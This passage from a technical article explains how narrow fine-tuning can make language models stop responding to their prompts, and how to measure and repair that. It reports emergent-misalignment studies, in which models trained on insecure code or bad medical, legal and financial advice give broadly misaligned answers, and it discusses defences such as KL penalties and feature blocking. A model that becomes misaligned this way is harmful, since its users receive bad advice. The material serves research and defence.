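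Likelihoods handle synonyms and short answers well. For example, "Paris" is far more likely after a question about the capital of France than after one about the capital of Italy. But a reply that opens by restating the question gets a very high $d$, whatever comes next. The developer also needs the probability of a chosen text after a chosen prompt, which is easy to compute with the model's weights but which a hosted service may not provide.

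### Matching replies to prompts

Another method is to show a judge one reply and $k$ prompts and ask it to pick the prompt that the reply answers. If the replies contain no information about their prompts, the judge will be right $1/k$ of the time on average, provided the correct prompt is in a random position.

This known chance level is the main advantage over a rating. A lenient judge can give a tea speech 60 out of 100 for coherence, but leniency doesn't help it guess which of four questions produced the speech.

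Accuracy needs the same correction for chance as overlap. If the judge's accuracy is $a_{\text{base}}$ on the base model and $a_{\text{ft}}$ on the fine-tuned one, the retained accuracy is

$$\frac{a_{\text{ft}} - 1/k}{a_{\text{base}} - 1/k}.$$

For example, suppose a judge with four options is right 97% of the time for the base model and 34% for the fine-tuned one. Subtracting the 25% expected from guessing gives 0.09/0.72, or about 0.13. With 100 prompts, the 95% interval for the 34% runs from about 25% to 43%. The low end is close to the guessing rate, so it would be hard to rule out that the model had stopped using its prompts altogether.

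Accuracy also sets a lower limit on the mutual information between prompt and reply, through Fano's inequality. With four equally likely prompts, 97% accuracy means that the replies carry at least 1.76 of a possible 2 bits about which prompt the model received. At 34%, the minimum is only 0.03 bits. The true figure may be higher, because a better judge might identify the prompt more often.

The other prompts determine how hard the test is. If they are about tax, cooking and history, the judge can match a reply about tyres to its prompt by topic alone. If they are also about tyres, such as how to choose one, how to store one and what pressure to use, the judge can succeed only if the reply responds to the particular request. Running both versions distinguishes a model that ignores the specific request but stays on topic from one that ignores the topic too.

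Judges may also favour an option because of its position. When Li and colleagues had a language model compare pairs of replies, they submitted each pair in both orders to counter this bias. With four prompts, the developer can shuffle their order and repeat the question.

Matching still works with paraphrase and with replies in another language, as long as the judge understands both languages. It fails when a reply mentions the subject of its prompt without answering it, as when the tea model mentions the flat tyre but only recommends a cup of tea.

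### Comparing replies with one another

If a model gives everyone the same speech, its replies to different prompts will resemble one another. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, measured this alongside the variety of replies to one prompt. For a diversity measure $D$ and $N$ prompts, they computed

$$D_{\text{per}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} D(\text{replies to } x_i), \qquad D_{\text{across}} = D(\text{one reply to each prompt}).$$

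They used 500 prompts with 16 replies each. One measure was 1 minus the average cosine similarity between embeddings, which are vectors that represent a text's meaning. The others were the number of distinct word sequences, adjusted for length, and how often sentences from different replies contradicted or implied each other.

Kirk and colleagues compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for replies that people are predicted to prefer. When the models summarised Reddit posts, RLHF greatly reduced how much summaries of the same post varied, by two of the three measures. Variety across different posts fell only slightly, but the researchers took this drop as evidence of mode collapse across prompts, in which the model tends towards one style of text whatever the input.

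The gap $D_{\text{across}} - D_{\text{per}}$ is a better measure of the prompt's influence than $D_{\text{across}}$ alone, because $D_{\text{across}}$ also includes the variety of replies to a single prompt. Low diversity across prompts is therefore not enough to show that the prompt has lost its influence. With embeddings, the gap is the average similarity of replies to the same prompt minus the average similarity of replies to different prompts. The table shows some invented values.

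| Model | Similarity, same prompt | Similarity, different prompts | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.70 |
| Answers with a sentence about tea | 0.87 | 0.25 | 0.62 |
| One fixed speech about tea | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Varied speeches about tea | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.00 |

If the model ignores the prompt, replies to the same prompt are on average no more similar than replies to different prompts, so the gap between the two averages is zero however varied the replies are. The gap also shrinks a little for the model that works as intended, because every reply contains a similar sentence about tea. Deleting those sentences before the comparison removes most of this effect.

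By this standard, Kirk and colleagues' results do not show a loss of prompt dependence. RLHF reduced $D_{\text{per}}$ much more than $D_{\text{across}}$, so the gap between the two grew on the embedding measure. They also found no meaningful differences in diversity between models trained to follow general instructions. They suspect their measures suit short texts better, and note that text length affects most of these measures.

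Comparing replies can still reveal a failure that a judge misses when it rates them one at a time. Suppose three users ask how to relax, what to offer guests and what to do on a rainy afternoon, and the tea model tells each of them to brew a pot of Assam. Each reply is sensible, so a judge rating them separately could give all three full marks and miss that the model said the same thing to everyone.

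Bajaj (2026) makes a general argument of this kind in *Evaluation Blindness*, a term for the state in which a system is failing while every measure in use looks normal. One case is mode collapse during reinforcement learning, where each output can score highly because the collapse exists only in the distribution of outputs. Bajaj bases this case on known phenomena rather than an experiment.

Bajaj also cites a simulation from Pandey's *Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild* (2026), in which accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five weekly periods while the diversity of outputs fell by a factor of about 6.5. Pandey drew 100 outputs a week, from 20 categories at first and from only three by the end, and held accuracy in that range by design. The figures therefore illustrate how such a collapse would look, but they are not evidence that accuracy stays flat when a real model collapses.

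Normalised entropy can hide a loss of variety. In Pandey's simulation, it was 0.98 with 20 categories and still 0.97 in one of the weeks with eight, apparently because it was divided by the maximum for the categories still in use. Dividing by the maximum for the original 20 would give about 0.68 for that week and 0.32 for the last one. A developer who tracks variety should therefore always divide by the maximum for the base model's categories.

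Benchmarks have begun to include comparisons across outputs. *MAxBench* (2026) keeps the three scores from *AxBench* and adds a diversity score, based on a list of every instance of a concept in a set of outputs. If a model steered towards animals mentions only cats, its diversity score will be low even if each reply is perfect. The score measures variety within the trained behaviour, so a developer would still need the gap or a matching test to tell whether the prompt matters.

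### Testing explicit instructions

Tests that use instructions a program can check, such as IFEval, don't need a judge. They can also detect large drops in instruction following, such as the one O'Neill and colleagues found after eight epochs of training on customer-support data.

A model can satisfy some instructions by accident. One trained on short responses will pass "Answer in fewer than 50 words" even if it ignores the instruction. This can be detected by sending each question with and without the instruction and comparing how often the replies comply. In a hypothetical example, the base model might comply 98% of the time with the instruction and 20% without it, a difference of 78 points. A model fine-tuned on short responses might comply 95% of the time with the instruction and 94% without it, a difference of only one point.

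A model can follow a formatting rule while ignoring the subject of the prompt, for example by writing a speech about tea in lower-case letters when asked for a lower-case reply about something else. The test therefore needs some tasks whose answers depend on the content of the prompt. Costa and Vicente's shuffled tables are a good example, because a guess or a memorised answer will usually be wrong. However, a model may still be able to look up a number in a table after it has stopped answering open-ended questions, so passing such a test is weak evidence that it still responds to prompts in general.

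Prompts with several steps can reveal when a model has only partly stopped following the prompt. Kirk and colleagues built a set of sequential instructions in which later steps often depend on earlier ones and a satisfactory reply must complete every step. The developer of a tea model could count the completed steps at each checkpoint, and might find that the model still begins the task but starts writing about tea before finishing it.

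### Choosing a second measure

Word overlap takes so little compute that it can be measured at every checkpoint. If it drops, matching is a good follow-up, since it needs only the replies and synonyms do not distort its results. If overlap stays high, the developer should ask a judge whether each reply answers its question, because a reply can depend on the prompt without being helpful. The table assumes the developer has not removed restated questions and has tested any judge on mismatched pairs.

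| Measure | Cost | Access needed | Answer in synonyms | One-word answer | Question restated, then ignored | Same advice for every question on a topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | Very low | Replies | False alarm | False alarm | Missed | Often missed |
| Relevance rating | One judge call per reply | Replies | Handled | Handled | Usually caught | May be missed |
| Likelihood difference | Two scoring passes per reply | Token probabilities | Handled | Handled | Missed | Caught if $x'$ is on the same topic |
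| Matching | One longer judge call per reply | Replies | Handled | Handled if the answers differ | Missed | Caught if the options are on the same topic |
| Similarity gap | Several replies per prompt and an embedding model | Replies | Handled | Handled if the answers differ | Missed | Caught if the prompts are on the same topic |
| Checkable instructions | Low | Replies | Handled | Depends on the instruction | Missed if the rule concerns only format | Missed if the rule concerns only format |

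## Preventing and repairing the loss

When a second measure confirms that retained overlap has dropped, the easiest remedy is to return to an earlier checkpoint or retrain at a lower learning rate. If no checkpoint both shows the behaviour and answers the question, the developer has to change the training data or the loss function. Researchers have tested most of these changes on emergent misalignment, but only two on anything close to prompt dependence.

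| Remedy | Failure on which researchers tested it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Training responses that also answer the question | Apparently none | Time to write better responses |
| Examples without the behaviour | Loss of answers on unrelated tasks; emergent misalignment | More data, and no behaviour on some prompts |
| KL penalty | Emergent misalignment | Access to the weights, and often a weaker behaviour |
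| Two-stage training with a removable prompt | Loss of answers on unrelated tasks | Access to the weights, and an extra stage of training |
| Blocking internal features | Emergent misalignment | Access to the weights and a tool for reading the model's features |

### Responses that answer the question

Training on responses that answer their questions encourages the model to use the prompt, which it doesn't need in order to produce interchangeable speeches about tea. For example, a better response to the question about the tyre explains the repair and then recommends tea.

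The developer can check this before training by computing the content-word overlap between each training prompt and its response. If the responses share no more content words with their own prompts than with shuffled ones, the model probably has little to gain from using the prompt. It also helps to vary the wording of the tea sentence and to put it after the answer, so that the responses do not share an opening.

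The base model can write these responses itself. The developer tells it to answer each question and then recommend tea, collects the replies, and trains on them with the instruction removed. Since the base model already gives its own answers a high probability, most of the training loss should come from the tea sentences, and training should change little else.

Some indirect evidence supports using the model's own answers. In *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models on insecure code or on bad legal, medical or security advice, with 5% harmless general examples mixed in. The 32-billion-parameter model gave incoherent answers to 6.4% to 8.3% of general questions when the responses in the added examples came from an existing dataset, and to 0.1% to 4.3% when the original model had written them.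 These results come from single runs and concern the added examples rather than the narrow ones.

The drawback is a weaker training signal for the behaviour. If the tea sentence takes up 15 of a response's 150 tokens, it contributes only a tenth of the terms in a loss averaged over tokens, so the model may need more steps to learn it.

### Examples without the behaviour

In the toy model of the tea phrase, every training response contained the phrase, so the shift $b$ could only grow. Suppose that the responses to drinks questions still contain it but the responses to tyre questions do not. One training step then changes the weights by

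$$\Delta b = \frac{\eta}{2}\big[(1-p_+) - p_-\big], \qquad \Delta w = \frac{\eta}{2}\big[(1-p_+) + p_-\big].$$

The two kinds of example move $b$ in opposite directions, but both increase $w$, the effect of the prompt. If training begins at the original starting point, where the chances of the phrase are 0.88 and 0.12, $b$ does not change.

This works only if the prompt predicts which responses lack the phrase. If the developer deletes the phrase from a random half of the responses, the loss is lowest when the model gives the phrase a probability of 0.5 after every question, so the prompt has no influence on whether it appears.

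A developer who wants tea in every reply cannot use tea-free answers to ordinary questions, and so must rely on the differences between the answers to keep the model responsive to the prompt. A few examples in which the user asks for no mention of tea and the reply leaves it out would still suit most products. They might also prevent the loss that Dierking and colleagues found, where models stopped following requests to go against their training.

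*Two-Stage LLM Fine-Tuning with Less Specialization and More Generalization* (Wang, Si and colleagues, 2022) reports the experiment that comes closest to testing such contrasts on prompt dependence. The researchers took mT5, a 13-billion-parameter model that had only been pretrained, and fine-tuned it to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Every training response was "True" or "False". They then gave the model trivia questions, each with one worked example in the prompt. After 300 fine-tuning steps, 90% of its replies were "True" or "False".

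They also trained the model on English-to-French translation and on a mixture of the two tasks. The table shows the percentage of exactly correct answers on two sets of questions from neither task.

| Fine-tuning data | TriviaQA | Web questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6% | 9.7% |
| True-or-false judgements | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Translation into French | 3.2% | 0.9% |
| Both tasks mixed | 15.8% | 9.7% |

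Training on either task alone nearly destroyed the model's ability to answer, while training on the mixture preserved most of it. This is probably because a model trained on both tasks has to use the input to tell whether to produce a verdict or a French sentence. The mixture did not protect summarisation, however, and the mixed model scored 0.4 on the XSum test, compared with 6.4 before fine-tuning. The measure also does not quite capture prompt dependence, because the choice between "True" and "False" can still depend on the question.

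In Kaczér and colleagues' experiments, mixing a few general examples into the training data confined a behaviour to the subject it was trained on without weakening it much. The seven-billion-parameter model trained on bad legal advice gave misaligned answers to 25.3% of general questions. With 5% harmless examples mixed in, that rate fell to 2.3%, while the rate on legal questions fell only from 22.7% to 21.2%. The gain was smaller for medical advice, where the rate on general questions fell from 19.8% to 4.4%.

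They also tried choosing the added examples instead of drawing them at random. For each candidate $d$, they compared the average loss of several deliberately misaligned models with that of the aligned one:

$$s_d = \frac{\bar L_{\text{mis}}(d) - L_{\text{aligned}}(d)}{L_{\text{aligned}}(d) + \varepsilon}.$$

A high score means that fine-tuning has made a response much harder to predict, and the small constant $\varepsilon$ stops very low losses from dominating the ranking. Many of the top-ranked examples were refusals, which made the models less coherent, so the researchers filtered them out. The filtered selection beat random examples on all four datasets for the smaller model, but on only two for the larger one.

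A tea developer could use the same score with the over-trained checkpoint in place of the misaligned models. The highest-scoring examples would be ordinary answers that the checkpoint has become least likely to give. Nobody appears to have tried this for prompt dependence.

### Penalising distance from the base model

A KL penalty charges the model for changing its predictions where they should stay the same. The developer needs a second dataset, $G$, of general prompts with ordinary responses, and minimises

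$$L_{\text{total}}(\theta) = L_{\text{narrow}}(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim G}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\,\|\,p_0(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)\right].$$

- $L_{\text{narrow}}$ is the usual average loss on the narrow training examples, which teaches the behaviour.
- $p_\theta$ and $p_0$ are the probabilities that the fine-tuned model and the base model give to every possible next token.
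- $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\sum_v p_\theta(v)\ln\frac{p_\theta(v)}{p_0(v)}$ over all tokens $v$. It is zero when the models agree, and large when the fine-tuned model favours a token that the base model considers unlikely.
- $\lambda$ sets how much of the behaviour the developer will give up to stay close to the base model.

Suppose the base model would begin its reply to a tax question with "Few" with a probability of 0.001, and over-training raises this to 0.9. If the other tokens keep their relative proportions, the divergence at that position is $0.9\ln(0.9/0.001) + 0.1\ln(0.1/0.999)$, or 5.9. But the divergence at later positions is measured after the correct opening of the general response, where the two models may still agree. If they do, the average divergence over 100 tokens is only 0.06. Tracking the divergence on the first few tokens separately makes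 the change easier to detect.

The Hugging Face user cds-jb, in *em-bad_medical-narrow*, describes two published models that isolate the effect of the penalty. Both are LoRA fine-tunes of Qwen3-14B, trained for one epoch on the same 7,049 examples of bad medical advice with the same settings. One used plain supervised fine-tuning, and the other added a KL penalty, with a weight of 0.658, on a separate set of harmless general responses. Each test had eight questions, with 50 replies to each.

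| Model | Misaligned replies to general questions | Misaligned replies to medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.0% | 2.2% |
| Plain fine-tune | 23.8% | Not reported |
| Fine-tune with KL penalty | 3.8% | 32.2% |

The penalty removed most of the misalignment on general questions, but much of it remained on medical ones. cds-jb reports that the plain model also misbehaves on medical questions but gives no rate, so it is unclear how much of the trained behaviour the penalty removed. The test did not measure how much the replies depend on the prompt, but the penalised model's general replies averaged 97 out of 100 for coherence, and its printed reply to a question about quick money addresses the question.

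The penalty's effect depends heavily on which prompts it is applied to. Kaczér and colleagues applied it to the narrow training data, with a weight of 0.1. This reduced misalignment on general questions by about 90% or more for the smaller model, but it also reduced the trained behaviour by 31% for medical advice and 62% for legal advice.

A penalty on the training data can weaken the behaviour being trained. Suppose the base model has a 1% chance of using the tea phrase, and training minimises $-\ln p$ plus $\lambda$ times the divergence on the same prompt, where $p$ is the fine-tuned model's chance of using the phrase. The best value of $p$ is 99.6% when $\lambda$ is 0.1, but only 37% when $\lambda$ is 0.658. A penalty on separate prompts avoids this direct conflict.

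The conflict was stronger when the researchers trained the model on arithmetic problems in which the usual operators had swapped meanings. The model solved 30% to 38% of the problems without the penalty, but 1% or fewer with it, no better than before training. The same penalty did no harm on questions in Faroese, a language the model had probably seen little of. Accuracy there was 45% with the penalty and 42% without it.

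If a behaviour should appear everywhere, the penalty conflicts with it even on separate prompts, because the base model does not recommend tea after a tax question. The developer could compute $p_0$ with an added instruction to answer and then recommend tea, and leave that instruction out of the fine-tuned model's prompt. The penalty would then favour an answer followed by a tea recommendation over a speech about tea. This variant follows from the formula but needs testing.

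*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (2026), by Soligo, Turner and colleagues, offers a reason why the effects of a plain fine-tune spread beyond its subject. According to Kaczér and colleagues' summary, general misalignment takes a smaller change to the weights than misalignment on one subject, and is a more stable solution. A KL penalty suppressed general misalignment, but the misalignment returned after a little training without the penalty. Learning to talk about tea after every prompt may likewise be a simpler change than learning to talk about it only in the right places. If so, the developer should keep the penalty on until training ends.

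### Moving the format into a removable prompt

Early stopping would not have prevented the loss in the true-or-false model, because the model learned the format of the responses before it learned the task. Wang and colleagues call this format specialisation. They separated the two kinds of learning by shuffling the labels in the training data. The responses were still "True" or "False" but were unrelated to the sentences, so the model could learn only the format from them. At the first step, the gradient from the shuffled data pointed in almost the same direction as the ordinary gradient, with a cosine similarity close to 1. After 400 steps, the similarity was about 0.2.

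Their method, ProMoT, gives the format somewhere else to go:

1. Freeze the model and train a soft prompt, a short series of adjustable vectors placed before the input.
2. Freeze the soft prompt and fine-tune the model with it still attached.
3. Keep the soft prompt for the trained task, and remove it for tasks with a different format.

The soft prompt is too small to learn the whole task, but it can learn to produce "True" or "False". That format contributes little to the loss in the second stage, so the model's own weights don't need to change as much to produce it.

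With ProMoT, the model scored 92.8% on the true-or-false task, compared with 92.1% after ordinary fine-tuning. It answered 17.6% of the TriviaQA questions correctly, the same as before training. Translation still got worse, with the English-to-German score falling from 4.0 to 2.0. The order of the stages was essential, as accuracy on TriviaQA was 0.8% when the researchers trained the soft prompt and the model together. Including an ordinary written example in the training prompts did not help either.

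ProMoT would solve only part of the tea developer's problem. Wang and colleagues removed the soft prompt before testing unrelated tasks, and doing so might also remove the tea content from the model's replies. They did not show that a model can keep the trained format and answer an unrelated question in the same reply. Their models had fewer than 15 billion parameters and no chat training, so it is unclear how well the method works on current chat models.

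### Blocking internal features

*BLOCK-EM* targets the changes inside the model. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a layer's activations into many features, most of which are inactive at any moment. The researchers compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a misaligned fine-tune of it and listed the features that had changed. They kept 20 after testing which features could cause misalignment in the original model when strengthened or weakened, and reduce it in the fine-tuned model when adjusted in the opposite direction.

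During a new fine-tune, an extra term penalises these features for moving in the harmful direction. For features that rise with misalignment, it is

$$L_{\text{block}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k}\max\big(0,\; z_k^{\theta} - z_k^{0}\big)^2\right],$$

where $z_k^{\theta}$ and $z_k^{0}$ are the activations of feature $k$ in the fine-tuned and base models. A second term with the signs reversed covers features that fall. Unlike a KL penalty, this leaves all other changes free.

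At one setting, misalignment fell by 93% on average across six kinds of bad advice or insecure code. The trained behaviour weakened by about 4%, and incoherent replies rose by 2.7 percentage points. Incoherent replies included off-topic ones, so the method cannot have made many models ignore their prompts. However, the combined figure does not show whether the method would prevent models from ignoring their prompts.

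When training continued for two epochs on bad financial advice with a fairly strong penalty, about 32% of replies to the general test were misaligned. The penalty term had stayed close to zero, so the blocked features had not come back. The misalignment disappeared when the researchers replaced the activations at the blocked layer with the base model's for each new token, so the cause was at or before that layer, probably in features outside the original 20. Blocking 100 features reduced the misalignment but did not eliminate it.

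Suitable features could be harder to find for a tea model. A feature that makes the model talk about tea is part of the wanted behaviour, and there may be no separate feature for leaving the question unanswered. The method also requires a sparse autoencoder for the right model and a damaged copy of that model for comparison.

### Repairing a model that has already stopped answering

The safest repair is usually to start again from the base model with better data. With LoRA, the developer can return to the base model by discarding the adapter. On a hosted service that gives no access to the weights, the developer may only be able to change the data and the basic training settings.

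If starting again is impractical, a little further training may repair the model, as it did for Dierking and colleagues' models. This is most likely to work when the likelihood difference $d$ is still high for good fixed answers.

If the fine-tune uses LoRA, the developer can also multiply the adapter by a number between 0 and 1, which moves the model partway back to the base model without further training. In the toy model after 20 units of training, the chance of the tea phrase was 0.94 after the tyre question and 0.96 after the drinks question. Halving the changes to both weights lowers these to 0.59 and 0.93. The prompt matters again, but the behaviour is much less reliable after the tyre question. A real model may respond less smoothly, so the developer should measure the behaviour rate and retained overlap at several scales.

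After any repair, the developer should test the model on prompts that were not in the added examples, with and without the system prompt from the original training.
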